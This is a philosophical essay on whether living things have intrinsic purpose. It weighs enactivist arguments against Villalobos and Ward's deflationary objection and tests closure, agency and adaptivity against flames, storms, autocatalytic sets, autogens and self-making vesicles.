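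A bacterium still seems obviously directed at its surroundings and not at its own receptors, which Villalobos and Ward attribute to the observer's position. Observers are outside with the sugar, in the gap between the organism's motors and its sensors, so everything else in the loop seems to converge on the place where they are. Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, make the same point with an example from Maturana. An observer small enough to live in the gap between two neurons would regard that gap as the world, and the rest of the circuit, including muscles and landscape, as directed towards it.

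Villalobos and Ward compare having a direction to approaching. A train is approaching for people at one station and leaving for people at another, and inspecting the engine won't settle which it is really doing. They don't object to talk of a bacterium's direction in this relative sense, as long as we don't treat the direction as a property of the bacterium's own sensing and acting.

Enactivists can answer that they never relied on circularity alone. A bacterium also interacts with some things and not others, in ways that keep it alive. Villalobos and Ward reply that selective interaction is everywhere. Hot water draws matter out of tea leaves but not out of the tea bag, and a candle flame burns with oxygen but not with argon. In their view, neither circularity nor selectivity alone gives a system direction. They allow that the two together might, but they want to know why.

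The question is fair, but it isn't a refutation. Neither blade of a pair of scissors cuts paper alone, but together they do. We can explain how the blades cut together, however, and Thompson has no comparable explanation of how a circle and a selection add up to an aim. Villalobos and Ward also mention the philosopher Susan Hurley, who made the loop between perception and action central to her work without drawing the enactivists' conclusions about meaning and value. So accepting the circularity doesn't by itself commit anyone to those conclusions.

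Villalobos and Ward still allow that enactivists might justify their attitude to living things on other grounds, and even that both theories could tell us something sensible about life. The most obvious such ground is our own experience of being alive. But not every enactivist would be satisfied with that. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, a commentary on a later paper by Villalobos and Ward, argues that enactivism tries to justify its claims about purpose with scientific rigor. Anyone who takes that view has to answer the objection.

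### What follows from having no starting point

The objection is right about starting points, but Villalobos and Ward infer too much from it. In a central heating system, water circulates between the boiler and the radiators, and the circuit has no starting point. But the boiler heats the water and the radiators cool it, whatever the observer's viewpoint. Likewise, a bacterium's receptors bind molecules and its motors turn, regardless of who is watching. So some distinctions between the parts of a loop don't depend on the observer, although they don't give the loop a target.

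Villalobos and Ward also consider only one form of direction, whether the loop points at one of its own portions as an arrow points at a place. But goals are more often states, such as being warm or fed, than places, and a loop can bring a system back to a state. If somebody opens a window in winter, the thermostat turns on the heating until the room returns to the set temperature of twenty degrees, even though the loop between the thermostat and the air has no beginning.

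This idea was familiar long before enactivism. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, brought purpose back into science in the 1940s by redefining it as goal-directed behaviour that depends on closed loops between sensors and effectors. For them, the circle gave a system its direction, so it seems odd to hold that a system has no direction because it is circular.

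Abramova and Villalobos deal with this by separating two kinds of directedness. When an organism seems directed at its surroundings, they repeat the point about where observers stand, and when it seems directed at a future state, they rely on Ashby's account, in which many stabilizing tendencies together can look like striving. They add that in living things some feedback mechanisms work by adjusting others.

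Abramova and Villalobos describe an animal that hasn't drunk for a long time. Its hydration falls below the normal range, which sets off sensing and movement. Its behaviour varies until something it does brings in water and restores the balance. An observer sees the animal get up, walk to the kitchen and drink, apparently in order to rehydrate. They conclude that this purpose is only an appearance. They compare it to the sun's seeming to go round the earth, which is natural to see from where we stand but is no guide to how the solar system works.

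The comparison doesn't quite fit. The correct account of what moves contradicts the statement that the sun goes round the earth, but the account of the thirsty animal doesn't contradict the statement that it went to the kitchen in order to drink. It could just as well describe what going somewhere in order to drink consists in. To show that the purpose is unreal, Abramova and Villalobos would have to say what a real purpose requires and then show that the animal lacks it.

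Enactivists can't simply accept this help, however, because it would also give a purpose to thermostats and perhaps to marbles in bowls, and they want something that separates organisms from both. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, says that in autonomous systems far from equilibrium, goals take the place of equilibria. Abramova and Villalobos agree that a thermostat without power stops working but stays in one piece, whereas an organism without energy falls apart. The disagreement is over whether a steady state counts as a goal when the system exists only while it keeps returning to that state. The objection that a circle has no direction can't settle this, because it is about the shape of the loop.

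### What the cell makes and what it only meets

Weber and Varela argue from the circle of production, in which enzymes make the membrane and the membrane keeps the enzymes together, not from the circle of sensing and acting. Thompson also distinguishes the two circles. In a passage that Villalobos and Ward quote, he says that metabolic closure brings about a bodily self, and that closure between the senses and the muscles brings about a further, sensorimotor self. Maturana thought of organisms as closed in both ways, but the objection that Villalobos and Ward build on his work concerns only sensorimotor closure.

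The difference matters because the sugar outside the cell is a link in the loop of sensing and acting, between what the motors do and what the receptors register next, but it enters the circle of production from outside. The bacterium makes its enzymes and its membrane, but not the sugar. Rubin and colleagues complain that people often confuse organizational closure with a feedback loop. They think the term should mean a circle of efficient causes, the causes that actually bring something about, through which a living thing produces and maintains the conditions of its own existence. The sugar isn't part of such a circle, because swimming affects how much sugar the bacterium meets but doesn't produce any.

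Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turn this into a test. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network, so that it would run down in isolation, and makes at least one other possible. Processes that don't depend on the system belong to the environment, even if the system affects them. By this test, the building of the membrane is part of the system, and the drifting of sugar through the pond is part of the environment. The result doesn't depend on where the observer stands, so even Maturana's tiny observer in the gap between two neurons would have to agree about which processes produce which.

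The claim that a living system has no inside or outside may hold for the loop of sensing and acting, but it fails for production. The line between inside and outside won't always follow the skin, though. A spider makes its web, and the web catches the flies from which the spider makes more silk, so by the test of production the web seems to be part of the spider. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about features of the environment that regularly depend on the organism. But this difficulty is about where the line runs, and an observer's preferences wouldn't settle it.

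The reply is also less useful for animals than for bacteria. Weber and Varela argue that a multicellular body is not itself an autopoietic unit, because it doesn't construct itself the way a cell does. In their view, a dog gets its autonomy and sense-making through the organization of its nervous system. The argument then depends on sensing and acting again, so Villalobos and Ward's objection applies.

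Even in bacteria, having an inside and an outside doesn't by itself give the circle of production a direction. It's as hard to say whether the enzymes are for the membrane or the membrane for the enzymes as it was to say whether the stimulus or the movement came first. Kant would have said that each is for the other. An enactivist may prefer to say that both are for the whole, whose continued existence is the purpose. But the whole exists just as long as the circle keeps going, and we still need a reason to call its continued existence a purpose rather than something that merely happens.

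The bacterium depends on the sugar, and the sugar doesn't depend on the bacterium. A circle of mutual production lacks this asymmetry. But one-way dependence doesn't show that a thing is trying to get what it depends on. A lake has the same one-way dependence on the river that feeds it, and we don't conclude that the lake is aiming at the river.

### The diver and the cliff

Barandiaran and colleagues have another reply, which concerns the loop of sensing and acting. They define an agent as an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and regulates that activity by norms. The second condition, which they call "interactional asymmetry", bears directly on Villalobos and Ward's claim that the loop is the same all the way round.

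It is difficult to say what being the source of an action means. The source need not supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird takes most of its energy from the wind, and gliding is surely something the bird does. Against the proposal that the source is whichever side's changes regularly come before the other's, Barandiaran and colleagues compare a person diving off a cliff with a person falling off it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, which are physically almost the same except for a split second at the top.

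They conclude that the diver's contribution is to change the conditions of the interaction. They write this as three equations:

- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), for some interval of time T

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Q is the whole set of conditions under which they affect each other, and p is some part of those conditions. In the first two equations, agent and environment each change depending on the state of both. These equations have the same form, so Villalobos and Ward's symmetry remains. In the third, the state of the agent alone changes some of the conditions for a time. While the diver stands on the rock, the ground holds her up. Then her leg muscles contract, the ground stops acting on her, and she is in free fall. There is no matching equation in which the environment does this to the agent.

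A gliding bird is a better picture of an organism than the one Abramova and Villalobos take from Maturana, who compared a living thing to a boat adrift without rudder or oars. The wind, the waves and the boat's shape fix its course at each moment, and it drifts for as long as it floats. The bird is also subject to the wind, but it changes what the wind does to it by making small movements of its wings. Maturana would rightly say that the bird's structure determines those movements too, but this doesn't remove the difference between the bird and the boat.

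This difference may not always separate the organism from its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent alters the conditions of the interaction systematically and repeatedly, whereas the environment typically doesn't alter them, or does so only by accident. Yet every day, nightfall changes what a leaf can exchange with the air. If the sun still doesn't count as an agent, irregularity can't be the reason. The reason is presumably that nightfall does nothing to keep the sun going, but that concerns maintenance rather than which side alters the conditions.

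Barandiaran and colleagues also admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat a condition as a parameter, which the agent alters, or as a variable, which agent and environment both affect. With a different choice, the third equation could merge into the first two and the asymmetry would disappear. They think some conditions, such as the diver's relation to the edge of the cliff, resist this treatment, but they say a principled account of the asymmetry would be highly desirable. Until someone provides one, Villalobos and Ward can object that the asymmetry still depends on an observer, in this case the modeller.

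Even if somebody does provide one, the asymmetry would show where an action comes from but not what it is aimed at. Barandiaran and colleagues note that asymmetry doesn't fully cover an action's being "somehow aimed at a particular outcome". Their example is the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease. The person is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor isn't aimed at anything. A kitten warmed by its mother is the opposite case, since the warmth is good for the kitten but the kitten isn't the source of it.

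Self-production doesn't guarantee the asymmetry either. When water enters a cell by passive osmosis, Barandiaran and colleagues count the cell as a self-producing individual but not as the source of what happens. They think fragile things must eventually start to regulate their exchanges, but they also allow for agents that aren't alive. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that life does not appear in any of the three conditions. If purpose depended on asymmetry, a self-producing cell might lack purpose and something without a metabolism might have it.

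Only the condition about norms introduces an end. Under the full definition, an agent must change how it interacts with its environment in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make it up. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, later examined this normative side of agency, including the contrasts between good and bad and between adaptive and maladaptive. But "helps to maintain" can be read in the same two ways as premise 2 of Weber and Varela's argument. It may describe the result of what the agent does, or it may mean that the agent acts for the sake of that result.

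A made-up case shows the limits of the two replies. Imagine a cell that makes all its own parts and opens and closes the channels in its membrane at random. It has an inside and an outside, and it keeps changing the conditions under which it exchanges material with the water around it. The water happens to contain so much sugar that the random openings let in enough. Nothing in this cell is directed at getting sugar, although the cell meets the test for closure of production and is the source of its own exchanges. If the channels opened more often whenever sugar ran low inside, we'd be much more inclined to say that the cell was seeking sugar. That response would be a primitive kind of adaptivity, which neither closure nor asymmetry provides.

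Real bacteria do respond to sugar, but Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a bacterium such as *E. coli* has no access to its own movement through space. It registers only whether the concentration of sugar around it is rising or falling, and it then swims in a way that tends to make the concentration rise. So we can describe it as heading towards the sugar only because we can see the gradient. The rise in concentration and the growth that follows when the cell feeds don't depend on us. But to call that growth the purpose of the swimming, and not just its usual result, we must already accept premise 3.

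## Comparison with flames, storms and reaction networks

One way to test whether a feature is enough for purpose is to look for it in nonliving things. If a flame or a storm has the feature, and nobody would say that it has a purpose, then the feature doesn't guarantee purpose in a cell either. Defenders of the feature can reply that the flame doesn't really have it, that purpose requires something more, or that the flame does have a purpose.

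That last reply exposes a weakness in the method. Most people judge, without giving a reason, that a flame has no purpose, perhaps only because they know it isn't alive. Somebody with a good theory of purpose could ask them to reconsider, as people once reconsidered whether whales are fish. The comparison works better against opponents who share the judgement, and enactivists seem to share it. Villalobos and Ward describe them as holding that all living things, and only living things, have purposes.

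### A candle flame

Villalobos and Ward compare their candle flame to Thompson's bacterium, which can live on sucrose because of how it is built. A flame lasts only while the air contains gases that can take part in burning. Oxygen and nitrogen dioxide can serve as oxidizers, and ammonia and carbon monoxide as fuel, but nitrogen, carbon dioxide and argon do not help it burn. So the candle's make-up determines which gases in the air keep the flame alight, much as the bacterium's make-up determines which molecules keep it alive.

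An enactivist may object that the bacterium also changes its surroundings, so each affects the other. Villalobos and Ward aren't convinced that this distinguishes it from a flame, since burning alters the surrounding gases and the gases alter the burning. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, quote a fuller description by the philosopher Mark Bickhard. The flame keeps itself hot enough to burn and vaporises more wax. It also heats the air, which rises, carries off the waste gases and draws in fresh oxygen. Bickhard calls this self-maintenance.

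The flame is an awkward case for Weber and Varela, who needed to explain why a fragile thing that renews itself should have a purpose. A flame is such a thing because its matter changes from moment to moment and it goes out if the burning pauses. Jonas drew attention to much the same facts about metabolism.

But a flame doesn't produce its own parts in the way a cell does. The wick and the wax come from a candle-maker, and the edge of the flame doesn't hold anything in. So an enactivist can fairly say that the flame isn't autopoietic. This saves the claim that self-production is enough for purpose, but it means that fragility, constant turnover and dependence on particular substances can no longer explain why the cell has a purpose, because the flame has them too.

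### Hurricanes

Flames are what physicists and chemists call dissipative structures, ordered patterns that huge numbers of molecules form while energy and matter flow through them. The patterns disappear when the flow stops. Mossio and Bich's other examples include hurricanes, oscillating chemical reactions, and Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below.

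A hurricane gets its energy from warm seawater. The water evaporates, the moist air rises, and the vapour gives off heat as it condenses. This makes the air rise faster, which pulls in more moist air across the sea. The storm weakens over land or cold water. Forecasters give each hurricane a name and follow it for days, although new air and water keep replacing what was in it. A hurricane is a distinct individual, at least for practical purposes, and it needs warm water in the sense that it can't continue without that water. Few people would conclude that it wants warm water, or that moving over land is a misfortune for it.

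Dissipative structures can also recover from disturbances. Ilya Prigogine, the chemist who did most to develop their theory, even credited them with managing their exchanges with their surroundings. So enactivists who point out that cells keep their form when disturbed need to explain what cells do that storms don't.

### Reactions that make their own catalysts

Autocatalysis comes closer to self-production. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. With enough raw material, the set makes more of all three. In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, Miguel García-Valdecasas argues that such a set is self-producing and self-regenerating, and that it has the kind of coherence Varela ascribed to autopoietic systems. Yet he thinks it has no purpose, because the reactions only yield more molecules and there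 is no self for whose sake they take place.

Maturana and Varela had already argued that autocatalytic reactions aren't autopoietic, because the reactions don't determine their own "topology", roughly their shape and limits in space. A flask or other container does that, and the reactions didn't make it. García-Valdecasas replies that the boundary is a matter of materials, whereas Varela said that a definition of life should be about processes. He also points out that Varela's 1979 definition of closure doesn't mention a physical boundary. Excluding autocatalysis might therefore be "somewhat arbitrary".

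This reply isn't convincing. A cell could perhaps make its boundary from different molecules, so the choice of molecules is a matter of materials. But making a boundary at all is something the network's processes do, and the original definition of autopoiesis includes it. The 1979 definition defines the wider notion of closure. So the example may show that closure in this wide sense isn't enough for purpose, but it doesn't show this for autopoiesis. García-Valdecasas also mentions snow crystals, which are a worse example because a crystal can be static.

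The example can easily be changed to include a boundary, however. Suppose one of the reactions also produces molecules that form a skin around the network and keep the catalysts together. The network would then make both its parts and its boundary. It's hard to see why the skin should give the reactions a purpose they lacked in the flask. Enactivists would have to explain how it does, or give up the claim that self-production by itself guarantees purpose.

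### Using up what keeps them going

García-Valdecasas also makes an argument about energy. He holds that self-organizing systems follow the principle of maximum entropy production, which is that a system with energy flowing through it organizes itself to produce entropy, or disorder, as fast as it can. This goes beyond the second law of thermodynamics, which requires only that the total entropy of an isolated system not decrease. On his account, a flame or a storm is orderly because an orderly flow gets energy and material through it faster. The more efficiently it does this, the sooner it exhausts the differences in temperature or concentration that drive it. For example, a hurricane that stays in one place stirs up cold water from below, which weakens it.

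García-Valdecasas concludes that flames, tornadoes and autocatalytic sets all tend towards their own destruction and are therefore poor candidates for having self-maintenance as a purpose. He thinks theories based on autopoiesis have the same problem, since they treat life as built from self-organization without explaining what keeps this tendency in check.

Physicists disagree about how widely the principle holds. Even if it holds for every flame and storm, it may not separate them from living things. Bacteria in a closed flask of sugar solution multiply until the sugar runs out. García-Valdecasas could answer that organisms often limit their consumption, and some bacteria form dormant spores when food is short. But limiting consumption goes beyond self-production, since a cell that couldn't do it would still make its own parts. Bickhard's description of the flame also remains correct, because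 the flame maintains the conditions for burning over a few seconds even though it uses up the wax over a few hours.

### Closure of constraints

Mossio, Bich and their colleagues Alvaro Moreno and Maël Montévil accept that many nonliving things have circular causes, and say that circularity is necessary but not sufficient for intrinsic purpose. They think Maturana and Varela were wrong to give up on purpose, and did so partly because they never defined closure clearly enough. Mossio and his colleagues' own theory, the organizational account, is probably the best reply to the comparisons.

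Philosophers often discuss the water cycle. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water from the lakes forms clouds again. Each stage helps maintain the others, so the cycle seems to meet a loose definition of closure. At least one philosopher, Georg Toepfer, has called it teleological, but Mossio and Bich want to exclude it on principle.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give the definition they rely on. Leaving out some technical detail, it has four steps:

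1. A process is a change in which one thing becomes another, written A → B.
2. A structure C is a constraint on that process if the process goes differently with C than without it, and if the features of C that make the difference are the same after the process as before.
3. One constraint, C₁, depends on another, C₂, if C₂ acts on a process that builds or repairs C₁.
4. A set of constraints is closed if each of them depends on another in the set and another in the set depends on it, and if the set doesn't divide into two separate closed sets.

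An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It binds briefly to the reacting molecules but has its original form again when the reaction is over. Blood vessels constrain the movement of oxygen, which would otherwise only diffuse through the body. Constraints channel energy but don't supply it. Montévil and Mossio say this is true even of the heart, which drives the blood, because the energy comes from chemicals in its muscle cells and the heart's architecture channels the release of that energy.

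Whether something is a constraint on a process depends on how long the process takes. El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, note that about 5.6 litres of blood go round the human body three times a minute. The vessels hardly change in that time, though over months the body rebuilds them. An enzyme also wears out eventually, and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, replace it by following a sequence in messenger RNA, which they read without using it up. So the enzyme depends on the ribosomes and the RNA, which are constraints on the process that builds it.

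Each constraint in a closed set must depend directly on another, in the sense that the other acts on the last step in producing some feature it needs. Montévil and Mossio add this condition to exclude looser arrangements, such as a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The definition also excludes structures that the system makes but that don't contribute to the rest of it, and structures that help the system but that it doesn't maintain.

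The water cycle fails this test because a cloud turns into rain instead of channeling its production while staying unchanged. The slope of the ground does channel the water, but the water cycle didn't make the ground. A river does partly dig its own bed, but Mossio and Bich reply that the water cycle would exist even if rivers didn't do this.

### The cell and the flame

The definition can be applied to a cell and a candle flame by asking of each structure what it channels and what maintains it:

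| Structure | What it channels | What maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell membrane | The spread of molecules, which it keeps close together | Enzymes that make its fatty molecules |
| Enzymes | Particular reactions | Ribosomes, following messenger RNA |
| Pumps and channels in the membrane | The movement of particular substances in and out | Ribosomes, which build them, and the membrane, which holds them |
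| Ribosomes | The building of proteins | Enzymes and other ribosomes |
| Candle wick | The rise of melted wax | Nothing in the flame, which slowly burns it |
| The flame's pattern of heat and rising air | The supply of oxygen and wax vapour | The burning that it feeds |

In the cell, every structure in the right-hand column except messenger RNA, which enzymes make, also appears on the left. Sugar comes from outside, but the cell consumes it as a material, so it doesn't need to belong to the closed set.

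A candle's wick is a constraint, but the flame doesn't maintain it. The only constraint the flame might be said to make is its own overall pattern. The flame fails the test for closure because each member of a closed set has to depend on another member, and a single constraint has no other member to depend on.

A flame might have a purpose even if it lacks closure. Mossio and Bich ground purpose in self-constraint, in which a system produces at least some of the constraints on its own activity. Closure is the form self-constraint takes in living things, but there might be simpler forms. Some theorists, including Bickhard, think dissipative structures help maintain the conditions they need. Others think outside conditions are enough to determine what these structures do, and that the observer reads self-determination into them.

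The flame is a harder case for the organizational account than the water cycle. Water would keep circulating even if rivers had no effect on their beds, but a flame that stopped heating its own fuel would go out. Mossio and Bich say they have argued elsewhere for self-constraint in dissipative structures, and that anyone who accepts it has to concede that such structures are "minimally teleological". So the account clearly separates the cell from the flame, but on one reading it attributes purposes to both.

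The autocatalytic set fits the definition of closure better than the flame does. A catalyst is a constraint, and in the ring of A, B and C each catalyst depends on another and helps to produce another, so the three form a closed set. Mossio and Bich cite autocatalytic sets as theoretical models of closure outside biology, though they wrote in 2014 that they knew of no clear example in real chemistry. They expected any such network to be so complex that it would be "at the edge" of the biological domain, and they were willing to call it intrinsically teleological. García-Valdecasas considers the same kind of network and finds no purpose in it. Comparing living things with non-living ones can't settle this disagreement, because the method relies on agreement about the non-living case.

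### Kind or complexity?

Montévil and Mossio say that a system is, in principle, either closed or not. *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* makes a stronger distinction. It says that constraints already have causal powers that come from how their parts fit together, and that closure is a second level of organization made up of such constraints. On this view, living systems differ from other natural systems in kind, not only in having more parts.

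A small change can make a difference in kind. Moving a switch a few millimetres closes an electric circuit and starts a current. When constraints form a closed set, the new feature is a division of labour. The membrane and the enzymes do different jobs, and each depends on the other's. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) defines biological functions as causal relations subject to closure, so by this definition a pump in a membrane has a function. Mossio and Bich say that the parts of a flame have none, even if the flame as a whole is minimally teleological.

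But if the flame might have a purpose without being closed, then closure isn't what separates systems that have a purpose from systems that don't. At most, it separates systems whose parts have functions from systems whose parts don't. Biologists have good reason to care about that difference, but enactivists and deflationists disagree about purpose, and the cell's extra structure doesn't settle that disagreement.

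Closure doesn't single out organisms either. Mossio and Bich accept that, in principle, a symbiosis, an ecosystem or a large climate system that includes living things could have closure, and that any system with closure would have purposes. A forest might then have the purpose of maintaining itself, in addition to the purposes of its trees. Some ecologists may welcome this, but a deflationist is more likely to see it as another counterexample.

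### Why self-constraint should bring purpose

Mossio and Bich argue that something has a purpose only if it exists because of its effects. A knife exists because it cuts, but this depends on people who want to cut things and so make knives. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps the heart beating. The heart's effects help maintain the heart without a maker. Mossio and Bich therefore identify an organism's goal with the conditions of its own existence, or at least those its activity helps bring about.

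They take this idea partly from Robert Rosen, the theoretical biologist whose work Thompson also used. Rosen held that if x brings about y in a closed system, then y is also the final cause of x, meaning what x is for, because y contributes to the existence of x. This doesn't require the future to act on the past, since today's heartbeat helps keep the heart going tomorrow. The circle appears only when we ask which parts depend on which and ignore the timing.

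This improves on Weber and Varela's argument because it shows where to look for a function, which talk of "concern" doesn't. For example, other constraints in the cell depend on the membrane, but none depends on the waste heat.

García-Valdecasas, following the philosopher Peter Hacker, objects that a heart is necessary for distributing oxygen but equally necessary for heart attacks, and nobody thinks hearts are for heart attacks. The example is weaker than it looks, because heart attacks don't help to maintain the heart or anything else in the body, so the organizational account doesn't count them as a function. But he is right that one thing can make another possible without existing for its sake, so showing that a body survives because its heart beats doesn't show that the heart beats in order to keep the body alive.

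Mossio and Bich could say that there is no further claim, because in a system that constrains itself, existing for the sake of an effect may just be existing because of that effect. If so, they have shown that organisms have purposes, and they can accept that flames have a modest purpose too. Someone who thinks that a purpose is more than this will regard closure of constraints as a very good description of how cells keep going, but will still ask, as Villalobos and Ward did, why circular organization and selective exchange should amount to an aim. Mossio and Bich describe the organization more precisely, but they answer that question only for people who accept their definition of purpose.

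### Deacon's alternative

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon starts from the idea that self-organizing processes tend to use up what drives them. In his theory, teleodynamics, which García-Valdecasas defends, purpose appears when two such processes prevent each other from reaching that point.

Deacon illustrates this with an imaginary molecular system that he calls an autogen. It combines an autocatalytic set with the kind of self-assembly that forms the shell of a virus. As a by-product, the catalysis makes molecules that join together into a shell. Shells form most readily where the catalysis is fastest, so they tend to enclose the catalysts. This cuts off the supply of raw material and stops the reactions before they use it all up. If something later breaks the shell and there is raw material around, the reactions begin again and make more shell molecules, which close the shell. If the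 pieces scatter, they may form two autogens.

García-Valdecasas says that the autogen is directed at an end because its processes work to preserve the whole, not just to continue. He thinks a collection of mutually dependent constraints isn't yet an individual and needs a higher constraint to hold it together. In an autogen, the link between the two processes provides that constraint.

In theory, the model resolves the worry about exhaustion, but a chemist could describe every stage of it without mentioning a purpose. The shell breaks, the reactions resume because raw material gets in, and they stop because a new shell keeps it out. If this is enough for purpose, we need to know why, just as we did with closure of constraints. García-Valdecasas tries to avoid assuming purpose at the outset by defining the autogen's target state as the physical arrangement in which its capacity to repair itself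 persists. But a marble in a bowl also returns to a particular state. The autogen differs from the marble because it rebuilds the mechanism that returns it to its target state, which is close to what proponents of the organizational account already say about cells.

An autogen also differs from a cell in that it may be completely inactive while its shell is intact. Maturana and Varela's networks have to stay active to exist, and Jonas thought this dependence on activity was what gave a living thing something at stake. On Deacon's theory, however, purpose could begin in something that is inert most of the time.

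### Explaining purpose or starting from it

Enactivists don't have to adopt the organizational account. *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness* (Gambarotto and Mossio, 2022) argues that the two programmes have different aims. It calls the study of closure and constraints "organizationism". Organizationists try to explain purpose by finding the arrangement of parts that produces it. Enactivists instead assume that organisms are purposive and use this to explain how organisms perceive, act and think.

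Gambarotto and Mossio trace the difference to Kant and Hegel. Kant couldn't see how to reconcile purposes in organisms with mechanical explanation, and organizationists have taken on that problem. Hegel left the problem unsolved, since he held that one can study an organism as a whole, in its interactions with its surroundings, without first explaining the whole by its parts. The division isn't strict, and Gambarotto and Mossio mention Di Paolo's 2005 paper as an enactivist work that also asks what organization an agent must have.

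Geneticists learned a great deal by assuming that genes existed, long before anybody knew what genes consisted of. Enactivists could likewise assume that living things have purposes, and the assumption would be justified if it led to discoveries about behaviour. But Villalobos and Ward object that purpose doesn't follow from the circular dynamics of living things, and enactivists who only assume purpose can't offer those dynamics as proof of it. They would have to borrow a proof from the organizationists or show that biologists can't explain behaviour properly without purposes. Weber and Varela, at least, seemed to be arguing for purpose and not only assuming it.

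*With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends the organizational account against Kant, who could conceive of parts depending on a whole only if they followed a plan. It argues first that Kant's view of causes was too narrow. He recognized only causes by which parts produce a whole, but constraints both result from processes and channel them, so biologists can describe how the whole arrangement affects its parts without leaving natural science. It also argues that no plan is necessary, because the whole that guides the parts is only the set of conditions they maintain for one another, and it exists as they do.

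This seems a good answer to the charge that purposes in nature would require a designer or a mysterious force, but it is less clear that what remains is a purpose. Kant held that an organism is more than complicated mechanism because of the idea of the whole. A deflationist can say that without that idea, only complicated mechanism is left.

*With Kant, Beyond Kant* also finds a problem within the account. In its simplest version, a closed system recovers from small disturbances, as a stretched rubber band does, and collapses if one of its constraints fails, because the others depend on it. Its only goal is to stay as it is. But a tadpole dismantles its own gills and tail and becomes a frog, which lives by different functions, so this version would count growing up as a failure.

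Some defenders reply that each stage has its own goal and that a continuous causal process links the stages, though nothing in particular has to survive from one to the next. This resembles Maturana and Varela's view that an embryo is complete at every moment, which was part of their case against purpose. The reply also requires the organism to control the change from one set of functions to another, and closure alone doesn't provide that control. Bich (2024) added regulation to closure as a basis for biological goals, so that the theory can apply to real organisms as well as minimal models.

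## Regulation in bacteria, vesicles and simulated cells

Di Paolo had made a similar addition to the theory of autopoiesis in 2005, because he thought self-production alone couldn't explain sense-making. A system either keeps its autopoietic organization or loses it, so autopoiesis only separates the living from the dead. A starving cell still produces itself, so by this standard it is doing as well as a well-fed one.

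This is a problem for Weber and Varela, who held that sugar and poison matter to a bacterium. Many doses of poison don't kill. If death is the only thing that can go wrong for a bacterium, a dose it survives is no worse for it than clean water.

### Drifting towards the edge

Every cell can survive only within a certain range of states. The boundary of this range is a little like the edge of a cliff. Someone walking towards a cliff in fog is as alive one metre from the edge as at a hundred, so if being alive is all that counts, nothing has gone wrong until she falls. But if she hears the waves getting louder and turns back, she has responded to her worsening situation while she could still change it.

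Adaptivity is the corresponding capacity in a living system. A system that has it can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings. When its state is close enough to the boundary of viability, two things happen:

1. The system responds differently to changes that are taking it towards the boundary and changes that are taking it away.
2. Its response slows or reverses the changes that were taking it towards the boundary, so that it doesn't cross.

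A cell with a thick wall might survive both fresh water and brine without doing anything about either. Di Paolo would count this as robustness rather than adaptivity. Every self-producing system must be robust to some extent, or the slightest disturbance would destroy it. But if the cell does the same thing whether the salt rises or falls, then on his account neither change is yet better or worse for it. Thompson, who had derived sense-making from autopoiesis alone, later accepted that it also requires adaptivity.

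This definition of adaptivity doesn't refer to purpose, as long as "responds differently" is used in the same sense as for a chemical reaction. So biologists can look for adaptivity in the laboratory, and they could find it and still disagree about whether they had found a purpose.

### Two cells short of energy

Two hypothetical cells each hold 10 units of energy. Each uses 2 units a minute and takes in 1, so it loses 1 unit a minute. A cell that runs out of energy falls apart. One cell does nothing and dies after 10 minutes. The other detects the fall in its energy and starts to move. After 4 minutes, with 6 units left, it reaches a place where it can take in 3 units a minute. It now gains 1 unit a minute, and by the eighth minute it is back to 10.

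After three minutes, both cells hold 7 units and are producing themselves, so autopoiesis gives us no reason to distinguish them. But one is already responding to the fall in its energy. Di Paolo would say the fall is bad for that cell in a sense in which it isn't yet bad for the other.

An experimenter couldn't identify the adaptive cell from a record of energy levels alone. Suppose a current carries a third cell, which does nothing, to the same rich spot in the same 4 minutes. Its energy falls to 6 and climbs back to 10, exactly as the second cell's did. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to intervene, perhaps by feeding both cells so that their energy never falls. The second cell would then stay where it was, while the current would still carry the third.

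I've also let the second cell move without using energy, which no real cell can do. If moving used 2 more units a minute, the cell would lose 3 a minute and die after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, well before it reached the food. It would have lived three times as long by staying put. It's natural to call this a failure, or even a small tragedy. A deflationist will say that a molecule inside the cell became scarce, which switched on a motor, which used up the energy. That account is true and leaves out no step, and it doesn't mention failure.

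### Vesicles that make themselves

Every known bacterium regulates itself in many ways, so there is no clear natural example of self-production without adaptivity. Chemists have come closer with vesicles, tiny bubbles with a skin of soap-like molecules.

In *A Chemical Model of Homeostasis*, Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi (2001) ran two competing reactions on vesicles of oleic acid, the main fatty acid in olive oil. In one, an oily precursor bound to the vesicles and broke down in the water into new membrane molecules. In the other, an oxidizing agent turned membrane molecules into a different substance. The vesicles grew and multiplied when the first reaction was faster, and decayed when the second was faster. When the two rates matched, the amount of membrane held steady even though its molecules kept changing.

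The three outcomes look like growth, maintenance and death, and the vesicles help to make themselves, because the precursor reacts where it can bind to membrane. But the steady state depended on rates that the chemists had set. If the vesicles began to decay, they did not speed up production or slow the loss. "Homeostasis" usually suggests that something corrects departures from a level, but here it means only a balance between gains and losses.

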